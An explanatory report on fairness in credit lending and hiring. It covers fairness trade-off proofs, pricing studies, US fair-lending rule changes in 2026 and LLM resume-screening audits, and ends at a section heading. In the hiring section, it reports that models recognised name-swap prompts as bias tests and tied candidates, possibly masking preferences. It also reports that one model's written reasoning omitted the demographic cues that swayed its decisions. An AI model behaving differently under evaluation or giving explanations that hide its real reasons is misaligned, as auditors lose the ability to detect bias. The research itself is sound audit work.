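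Viviano and Bradic's method also allows for legal limits. If the law requires blindness, the method searches only among blind policies and discards any that another blind policy improves on. The decision maker can then have equal treatment without needless losses, though outcomes will often still be unequal.

For some actions, only the outcomes are worth comparing. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) studies scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the emissions of coal-fired power plants. A scrubber affects every community that the plant's pollution reaches, so nobody can install one for poor people but not for rich people. The paper therefore compares the health benefits for communities with high and low Medicaid eligibility, while limiting the total cost.

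### Equal rates, equal errors and equal reliability

Some people would call outcomes fair if the lender makes mistakes equally often for women and men, or if approved women and approved men are equally likely to repay. These standards also conflict with equal action rates whenever the share of people who would repay differs between the groups.

Let p be the share of a group who would repay. Let t be the share of these people whom the lender approves, and u the share it approves among those who would default. The group's approval rate is then

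p·t + (1 − p)·u

Equal error rates mean that t and u are the same for women and men. Subtracting the women's approval rate from the men's leaves

(p_men − p_women)·(t − u)

If p differs between the groups, this is zero only if t = u. The lender would then approve people who would default as often as people who would repay, so its decisions would be no better than random selection at telling them apart.

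For reliability, let r be the share of approved applicants who would repay, q the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, and a the approval rate. Everyone is either approved or refused, so

p = a·r + (1 − a)·q

If a, r and q are all the same for women and men, p must be the same too. So if p differs, a lender that approves women and men at the same rate can't make both its approvals and its refusals equally reliable for the two groups.

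Suppose 80% of the men and 60% of the women would repay:

| Lender's rule | Approved: men / women | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Would repay, among approved | Would repay, among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 80% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Equal error rates | 78% / 66% | 90% / 90% | 30% / 30% | 92% / 82% | 36% / 18% |
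| Lottery | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 80% / 60% | 80% / 60% |
| Best 60% of each group | 60% / 60% | 75% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 0% |

Even a lender that never makes a mistake approves men and women at different rates. In the last row, the rates are equal and every approved applicant repays, so equal rates are compatible with equally reliable approvals. But to make the rates equal, the lender has to refuse a quarter of the men who would repay and none of the women who would.

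*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that similar conflicts arise for scores that estimate a probability. If a score is reliable in each group, its average in a group equals the share of that group who would repay, so the averages differ whenever those shares differ.

Their main theorem shows that dropping equal rates doesn't remove every conflict. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and z the average score of those who would default. Reliability requires

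p·y + (1 − p)·z = p

If p differs between the groups but y and z must be the same for both, the only solution is y = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, a score that is reliable in both groups cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who would repay and the same average in both groups among people who would default.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the corresponding conflict for yes-or-no classifications and uses it to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black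 defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes can't give both groups equally reliable high-risk ratings as well as equal false positive and false negative rates.

The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. If biased policing accounts for part of the difference between 51% and 39%, equal reliability with respect to those records matters less. Chouldechova considers equal rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to employment and admissions, where a decision maker may want or be legally required to hire or admit equal proportions from each group.

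## What does action fairness mean in credit lending?

The examples so far have mostly treated lending as a yes-or-no decision. Lenders also decide how much to lend and what to charge, and a policy can treat women and men equally in one of these decisions but not in another.

### Approval, limit and price

In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 70% of the men and 40% of the women have a long employment record. Suppose the lender approves everyone, but charges 8% interest to applicants with a long record and 14% to the others.

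| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100% | 100% |
| Offered a loan at 8% | 70% | 40% |
| Average interest rate offered | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Borrow, if half of those offered 14% decline | 85% | 70% |

The policy is blind and the lender approves women and men at the same rate, but it offers women interest rates that are 1.8 percentage points higher on average, or 180 more a year on a loan of 10,000. An auditor who compared only approval rates would miss this difference. If higher rates deter applicants, fewer women than men end up with a loan.

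Applying action fairness here requires treating the whole offer as the action. The action then has three possible values (refusal, a loan at 8% and a loan at 14%), and independence requires each to be equally common among women and men. The same applies to credit limits, since a card with a limit of 500 is not equivalent to one with a limit of 10,000.

Comparing interest rates alone can also mislead, because only approved applicants receive one. If the lender refused every woman without a record but kept lending to all the men, the women with loans would all pay 8% and the men would pay 9.8% on average. The lender would then appear to favour women.

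*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studied how machine learning affects both loan approvals and interest rates. The researchers used records of more than nine million American mortgages to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years, using a standard regression and then a more flexible machine-learning model. The flexible model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have a lower predicted risk under it than under the regression. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates by predicted risk, the flexible model widened the gaps in rates between racial groups. An earlier version of the paper also predicted that the model would slightly narrow the gaps in approvals, so a test of approvals alone would have shown an improvement.

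The gap in rates widened mostly because the model could use ordinary covariates flexibly, not because it could infer race. In the terms used earlier, the cause was mainly composition, not substitution, so removing proxies for race would have done little to narrow the gap.

Real prices are harder to judge, because a higher rate may reflect a higher risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by comparing American mortgages with the same credit-risk fee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take over the risk of default on many mortgages for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender therefore pays the same to cover the credit risk of any two borrowers in the same fee category. Black and Latino borrowers still paid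 more than others in the same category. This gap and similar ones on government-insured loans cost them over $450 million a year.

Lenders that priced loans by algorithm had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on government-insured loans from 2009 to 2015. The goal of maximising profit doesn't prevent an algorithm from basing prices on how much people shop around, even when differences in shopping around are unrelated to risk.

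The interest rate is also only part of the price, because American borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) found that minority borrowers with government-insured loans paid higher rates but fewer points, and that the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but the groups chose differently. This is good evidence against discrimination in the pricing of those loans, though it doesn't cover loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee.

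The best-known dispute about credit limits concerned the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and in March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It pointed out that spouses who share their finances can have different credit histories. For example, someone who uses only a partner's card may have little credit history of their own. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

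The inquiry's explanation is about people with different credit records, so it supports a conditional form of fairness. It does not imply that women and men had equal credit limits overall. If wives have thinner credit histories because their husbands hold the accounts, a policy that ignores sex will still reflect that difference in their credit limits.

The same questions arise when language models assess loan applications. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on real mortgage applications, randomly varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. With one OpenAI model, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval,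 and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate.

Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates. A lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining gap. The models are more than two years old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. Like any swap test, the experiment also checks only for blindness.

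### The loans nobody made

Lenders lack repayment data on the applicants they refused. This makes it especially hard to estimate what a fairness requirement costs, because the requirement changes decisions about people near the cut-off, many of whom were refused loans in the past.

Suppose 600 women without a long employment record applied under an earlier policy. Loan officers approved the 150 who gave the most convincing explanations for their employment gaps, and 120 of them repaid. The officers did not write the explanations down. A repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 300.

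| | Share who repay | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| The 150 with loans | 80% | +20 |
| The 450 without loans (unknown to the lender) | 60% | −60 |
| All 600 (unknown to the lender) | 65% | −40 |

An analyst who applies the 80% figure to everyone will expect the lender to gain 12,000 by approving all 600 women, but the lender would actually lose 24,000. The explanations are a hidden factor like those described in the first section.

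The analyst can also err in the other direction by counting every refused applicant as a defaulter, which lowers the repayment rate to 20% and makes each loan appear to lose 220. Without further assumptions, the records are compatible with any repayment rate from 20% to 95%, so the profit per loan could be anywhere from −220 to +80. Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar borrowers, a practice known as reject inference. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that refused and approved applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay.

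A lender can also buy the information by lending to randomly chosen people of the kind it normally refuses. Lending to 400 of them would show their repayment rate to within about five percentage points and, at a loss of 60 each, would cost 24,000. The later credit records of refused applicants who borrow elsewhere are cheaper to obtain, but another lender selected those people and may have charged them a different price.

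*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2022) used seven datasets to compare methods for making credit decisions fairer, with age as the sensitive attribute. Lenders could reduce unfairness to a reasonable level while losing relatively little profit, and methods that build fairness into the training of the model balanced the two well. But credit datasets normally contain only people who received credit, so the result is about sorting past borrowers more fairly. The cost of lending to people whom lenders used to refuse could be higher or lower.

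The same paper recommends judging a credit score by equal error rates rather than equal approval rates, but the missing repayment data also make error rates hard to measure.

### Less discriminatory models

A lender may be able to narrow a gap in approval rates while giving up almost no profit. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual applicants, especially those near the cut-off. Suppose one blind model earns 55 per applicant with a gap of 30 percentage points, and another earns 54.8 with a gap of 22. A lender that looks only at profit will choose the first and may never learn that the second exists.

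Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can defend a policy that burdens one group by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The defence fails if another policy, such as one using a second model, would serve that need about as well with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a policy a less discriminatory alternative.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that searches a class of simple scoring models for the one with the smallest disparity among those that meet set performance standards. The method can also prove that no better model exists in that class, which would help a lender defend itself in court.

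Such a search can produce flukes. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with a typical error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking model will seem to have a gap of only 2 or 3 points, but its gap on new applicants will be 10. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that definitions of a less discriminatory model have problems if nobody tests the model on fresh data. They conclude that no purely numerical definition will do and that the legal standard has to depend on what search would be reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits to such a search, but consider them weak.

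It is also unclear how much profit or accuracy a lender should have to give up for fairness. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, ended their work together in 2024 without agreeing on this. The monitor had identified a model with smaller racial gaps in approvals, but it was somewhat less accurate than the one Upstart was using.

### What federal law now requires

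The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status, and since 1976 also on the basis of race, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through a set of rules called Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact.

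The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and in force since July 21, reverses this. Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for the effects test. The official commentary adds that the act does not prohibit neutral criteria unless they function as proxies designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics".

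Under this reading, a lender may use the record rule even if another rule would be just as profitable and produce a smaller gap in approval rates. The lender breaks the law only if it chose the employment record to keep women out.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same view in June in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The office reasons that a decision made without regard to a protected characteristic would be the same if that characteristic were different. This is the swap test for blindness from the section on testing. The office accepts that unequal effects may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, so unequal approval rates can be evidence of a violation even though they are not a violation in themselves.

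The exception for proxies depends on the lender's purpose, not on how much a covariate reveals. Under the opinion, a lender would be intentionally discriminating if it based decisions on a neutral characteristic that it picked because it believed the characteristic would correlate with a protected one. In the regression example, however, deleting gender increased the weight on X from 1 to 1.5 without anyone choosing a proxy. A model with hundreds of covariates can rely heavily on gender in this way, and an applicant would have no obvious ground for complaint under the new commentary.

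The wording also covers proxies used to *help* a group. If a designer trains a blind model to raise women's approval rate, the model may learn to reward traits typical of women, as happened with hair length in the hiring simulation of Lipton and colleagues. Read literally, the commentary forbids this. It is less clear whether it also forbids a lender from picking the less unequal of two equally profitable models. Some lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still infer applicants' group membership to check their own results. The bureau declined because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation.

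The law allows a statistically sound credit score to use age, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The score may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable.

### Special purpose credit programmes

The act also lets lenders set up special purpose credit programmes to meet "special social needs". Under the old rules, a bank could design one for people who would probably not get credit under its usual standards, or get it only on worse terms, and could limit it to women or to a particular racial group. A bank could have tried to use such a programme to adopt something like the top-up rule, with extra loans for women without a long employment record.

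For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a programme. They may still use some other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused the loan because of that characteristic without the programme. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, says this practically eliminates programmes run by for-profit lenders. The requirements for non-profit lenders and for programmes authorised by law have not changed.

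The bureau believes few such programmes exist, so the direct effect on borrowers may be small. The legal effect is larger, because the programmes were the clearest way for a commercial lender to use the sensitive attribute openly. In August seven federal agencies also withdrew their joint statement on these programmes, in the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

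Regulation B also now gives less protection to people who have not yet applied for credit. It used to forbid "acts or practices" that would discourage them because of a protected characteristic, but now it forbids only statements that would do so. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that decisions about where to open branches or advertise will no longer count as discouragement by themselves. A lender's approval rates would not show how many people such decisions deter from applying.

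### The case for the rule and against it

The bureau argues mainly from the text of the credit act. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Its reasoning centered on a phrase that refers to effects, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected characteristic. The employment laws that allow such claims contain a similar phrase, but the credit act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of certain characteristics. The bureau says that the Federal Reserve Board, which previously held its role, relied on congressional reports and never asked whether the text supported the effects test.

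The critics answer that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which it first recognised disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The critics also point out that punitive damages under the act depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that there are degrees of intention, including reckless disregard for the law.

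The CFPB's reading of the text is simpler, but the 2015 decision supports it less than the CFPB suggests. The Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the housing law, which covers mortgage lending and, like the credit act, has no phrase about effects. The CFPB explains this by the section's exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and it finds no such exemption in the credit act. That distinction is reasonable, but a court could just as reasonably give more weight to the similar wording and to nearly fifty years of consistent practice by regulators.

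A second argument is that liability for unequal effects pushes lenders to balance their results by race or sex, and so to practise the discrimination that the law forbids. The bureau adds that this may be unconstitutional. Some methods, such as separate cut-offs, do carry this risk. But a lender can also narrow a gap without knowing any applicant's sex when it decides, either by dropping a covariate that has no predictive value of its own or by replacing its model with an equally good one.

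The critics' most important practical argument is that if a claim requires proof of intent, an applicant may have no way to challenge an automated decision based on a criterion that excludes many women and serves no purpose. A program has no motive, and its designers may not know which variables stand in for gender. The bureau answers that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and could hinder models that would expand access to credit, and that in any case Congress made the choice.

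The rule's cost analysis includes no figure for the effect on borrowers. The CFPB expects lenders to save money on statistical testing and on evaluating alternative lending strategies, meaning the search for less discriminatory models, and to experiment more with risk-based pricing. It acknowledges that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but believes that housing and state laws will limit the harm. If they do, they will also limit the savings, as the CFPB partly concedes.

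### Enforcement and the lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against many nonbank lenders, adopted the same position on August 7, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says the agency will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. It also criticizes the four-fifths rule and the practice of inferring race from names and addresses. The FTC will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in credit, and it has agreed to relax obligations from three earlier cases involving car dealers.

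According to the statement, no appeals court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit act. This seems inconsistent with the CFPB's rule, which lists two appeals courts that accepted such claims and two more that assumed they were allowed without deciding the question. The bureau says that neither of the first two courts analysed the act's text, and that one of their decisions was later set aside on other grounds.

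The agencies' view does not bind the courts. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so a borrower can still sue under the credit act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

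Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are asking courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC, the alliance argues that parts of the rule contradict the act, that the bureau did not properly answer objections or assess the costs, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect in July.

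The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The source is a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. The suit challenges the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose programmes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle that day as ongoing.

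### Housing law and the states

Federal enforcement of the credit act currently pushes lenders to ignore protected characteristics, and no longer to equalise approval rates. Unequal rates can still have legal consequences under other laws, but those laws don't require equal rates either, because a lender can defend a gap that it can justify.

| Lender's policy | Credit act, as the CFPB and FTC now read it | Laws that allow disparate-impact claims |
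|---|---|---|
| Record rule, to limit defaults | Allowed | Open to challenge unless the lender can justify it |
| Record rule, to exclude women | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Blind model that relies on proxies by accident | Allowed | Open to challenge unless the lender can justify it |

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans used to buy or improve a home or secured by one. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Act because of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. A bank could therefore face such a claim over a mortgage model but not, under the CFPB's reading, over a similar model for car loans.

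For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the rules depend largely on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law, and in May 2026 Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law. A lender that operates nationally may find it easier to keep testing all its models than to maintain a separate one for each state.

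State rules also face challenges. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule forces lenders to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. This objection is serious where a lender could close a gap only by treating applicants differently by race, but much weaker where an equally profitable blind model would narrow the gap. Lenders can find out how often such models exist only by looking for them.

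## What does action fairness mean in hiring?

A lender can approve everyone who is likely to repay, but an employer with three vacancies can hire only three people. Whether a woman gets the job therefore depends on who else applies as well as on her own covariates. Employers also decide in stages. A program may sort the CVs before a recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager makes the final choice.

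If 60 men and 40 women apply for three jobs, no choice of three people gives both groups the same action rate. With so few places, equal rates make sense only as a requirement on applicants' chances of being hired, or on results over many vacancies. Blindness applies even to a single vacancy, but if a program ranks the candidates, changing the gender in one file can also move other candidates up or down, so an auditor has to compare the whole rankings.

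The outcome is also harder to define than in lending. A loan is either repaid or not, but a "good" employee is usually someone whom managers rated highly, promoted or kept. If managers promoted women less often than equally able men, a policy that maximises promotions will hire too few women. Employers also have no performance records for people they never hired, just as lenders have no repayment records for people they refused.

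### How equal rates disappear at the next stage

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 100 jobs, and the men have more years of experience on average. A screening program invites the most experienced 20% of each group, which requires separate cut-offs. A manager who doesn't know about the cut-offs then hires the 100 most experienced of the 400 people invited.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
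|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, out of all applicants | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Hired, out of those invited | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 0.33 |
| Hired, out of all applicants | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.33 |

The manager's rule is blind, but it uses the same covariate again, which undoes the program's adjustment. An audit of the program alone would miss this and find perfect equality.

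Hiring rates can also differ because the program assesses women less accurately. If 150 of the invited men but only 90 of the invited women can do the job, a manager who judges ability perfectly will still find more men than women suitable. An employer that wants equal hiring rates therefore has to check the last stage, which the screening software's vendor doesn't control.

Having a person make the final decision does little to guard against a biased program. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little racial bias without recommendations, but mirrored the bias of the recommendations they received.

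### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known hiring program that learned from past applications is a tool Amazon began building in 2014. Reuters described it in October 2018, citing people familiar with the project. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and its developers had trained it on CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 they had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

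The wording of the CVs was a proxy for gender. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. A skill that nearly everyone lists can't distinguish one applicant from another, so a model has to rely on other differences, some of which were in how men and women write.

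Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't pick up others. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. It is therefore unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

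### What happens when only the name changes

An employer can now ask a general language model to assess CVs without training it on past hires. Researchers usually check whether such models are blind by using the swap test, changing only the name on a CV. The test can't show whether real male and female applicants would get interviews equally often, because both versions of the CV list the same qualifications.

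Recent studies have used this idea in different ways:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated a search in which models rank CVs by how well they match a job.
- An, Huang and colleagues, who summarise their work in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), had models score fictitious CVs from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random.
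- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models whether to invite fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs to a phone interview.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real CVs and added details about the employer, such as its name and a description of its culture.
- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had models rate applications, accept or reject them, and rank them.

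| Study | Models | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 | Rankings of CVs | White names favoured in 85% of tests, women's names in 11% |
| VoxDev | 5 | About 361,000 CVs | All models scored women higher; most scored Black men lower than white men |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model for race | White names favoured by 2.1 percentage points in the 2023 model; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
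| Karvonen and Marks | 7 | 111 CVs with employer details | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 40,726 requests, also covering lending and medical triage | No group difference remained after correction for multiple tests |

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, favoured White names by more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Later OpenAI models slightly favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while one later model favoured women by as much as 5.8. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White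 candidates. They suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases.

That explanation is plausible, but the trend over time depends on a single model from 2023. The form of the question matters too. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores, while Gao and colleagues found that it invited men more often. Wilson and Caliskan's models matched documents to jobs instead of answering questions about candidates, so their result is weak evidence about a chatbot that makes yes-or-no decisions.

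Details that seem irrelevant can also change the result. Karvonen and Marks told all their models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the gaps almost vanished. When they added a description of Meta from its careers page, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from the description made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

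The most recent results, from Vohra and Ravikiran, are reassuring about simple prompts. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Candidates at the top of a list gained about a tenth of a rank from that position, an effect comparable to or larger than any effect of race or gender. But the prompts left out the kind of employer details that caused the gaps in the other study, and the researchers used only 12 base CVs for hiring.

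The researchers also found that some tests are uninformative because the models recognise them as tests. When asked to rank four CVs that were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied every set of CVs that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether they were hiding a preference. To get an informative test, the researchers had to make the name comparison less obvious by using CVs of different quality.

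A small average gap can hide many unequal decisions. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the model with the largest racial gap, a small Llama model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3 points overall. But changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs (15%). The overall gap was smaller because many of these changes went in opposite directions and cancelled out. A strict reading of blindness allows no such changes. Some of them were probably caused by the particular names and not by race, which one could check by comparing two names from the same racial group.

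Averages over women and men can hide differences by race in the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If the groups are the same size, Black candidates average only 0.07 points below white candidates, so a test for race alone would find almost no difference. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4.

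Together, the studies suggest that names have small effects in most current models, and that these effects help women and Black applicants more often than they hurt them. But the effects are unstable enough that an employer has to test its own model with the prompts, job descriptions and CVs it uses.

### Clues in free text

Removing names doesn't make a CV anonymous. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* notes that employers may infer gender from other signals, and that the language of a CV is an especially rich source of them. As in lending, many weak clues can together identify gender, but they are harder to check in a CV, which can contain any word, than in a lender's file, where the lender can examine each column.

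Deleting the clues also deletes information. The chess captain's CV shows that she has led a team, and an employer can keep that information by removing only the word "women's". It is less clear how to handle a college, a sports team or a year of parental leave. Rewriting everything in neutral language may not help either. The same paper cites evidence that women who use less feminine language in their cover letters are less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs.

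Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding membership of a college alumni network to CVs without names. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. This experiment is closer to a test of whether race affects the decision along a forbidden path. It isn't strictly a test of blindness, because a blind policy may use college as a covariate. A college can also signal prestige or location, so race may not explain the whole difference.

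Reading the models' explanations didn't expose the problem. The researchers looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Since instructions had failed, they tried changing the model's internal workings. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about women and men. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents the attribute. They then replaced each list of activations, v, with

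v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If women average 4 on this measure and men average 2, the method sets it to 3 for everybody and leaves the rest of the activations as they were. The version they used makes this correction for race and gender together, at every layer of the model.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked for the college clue, although the researchers had derived the directions from other texts in which race and gender were explicit. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly for most models, with drops ranging from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

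The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer can apply it to an open model but not to a commercial one accessed over the internet. It is meant to keep race and gender from affecting the model's decisions, not to equalise interview rates among people whose qualifications differ.

### Title VII and the federal retreat

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that the employer could be liable even if it had not meant to discriminate.

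Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, so the government can't remove them by reinterpreting the statute as easily as it did in the 2026 lending rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains that an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

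An employer could therefore use a screening model that selects fewer women, but it would have to show that the model measures something the job requires.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). That September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was closing pending disparate impact complaints.

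The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 goes further and makes the claims themselves harder to win. It would treat employment practices as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Most screening models would pass that test, because an employer can plausibly connect almost any pattern in past hiring to the job.

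But the opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute. It also says that the EEOC's plan to rescind its selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, could make things harder for employers. They would lose an officially accepted way to prove that a test is related to the job, but would still be liable if they couldn't prove it.

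Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for public enforcement when software makes hiring decisions, because rejected applicants rarely know which program assessed them and cannot see the selection rates.

### Mobley v. Workday

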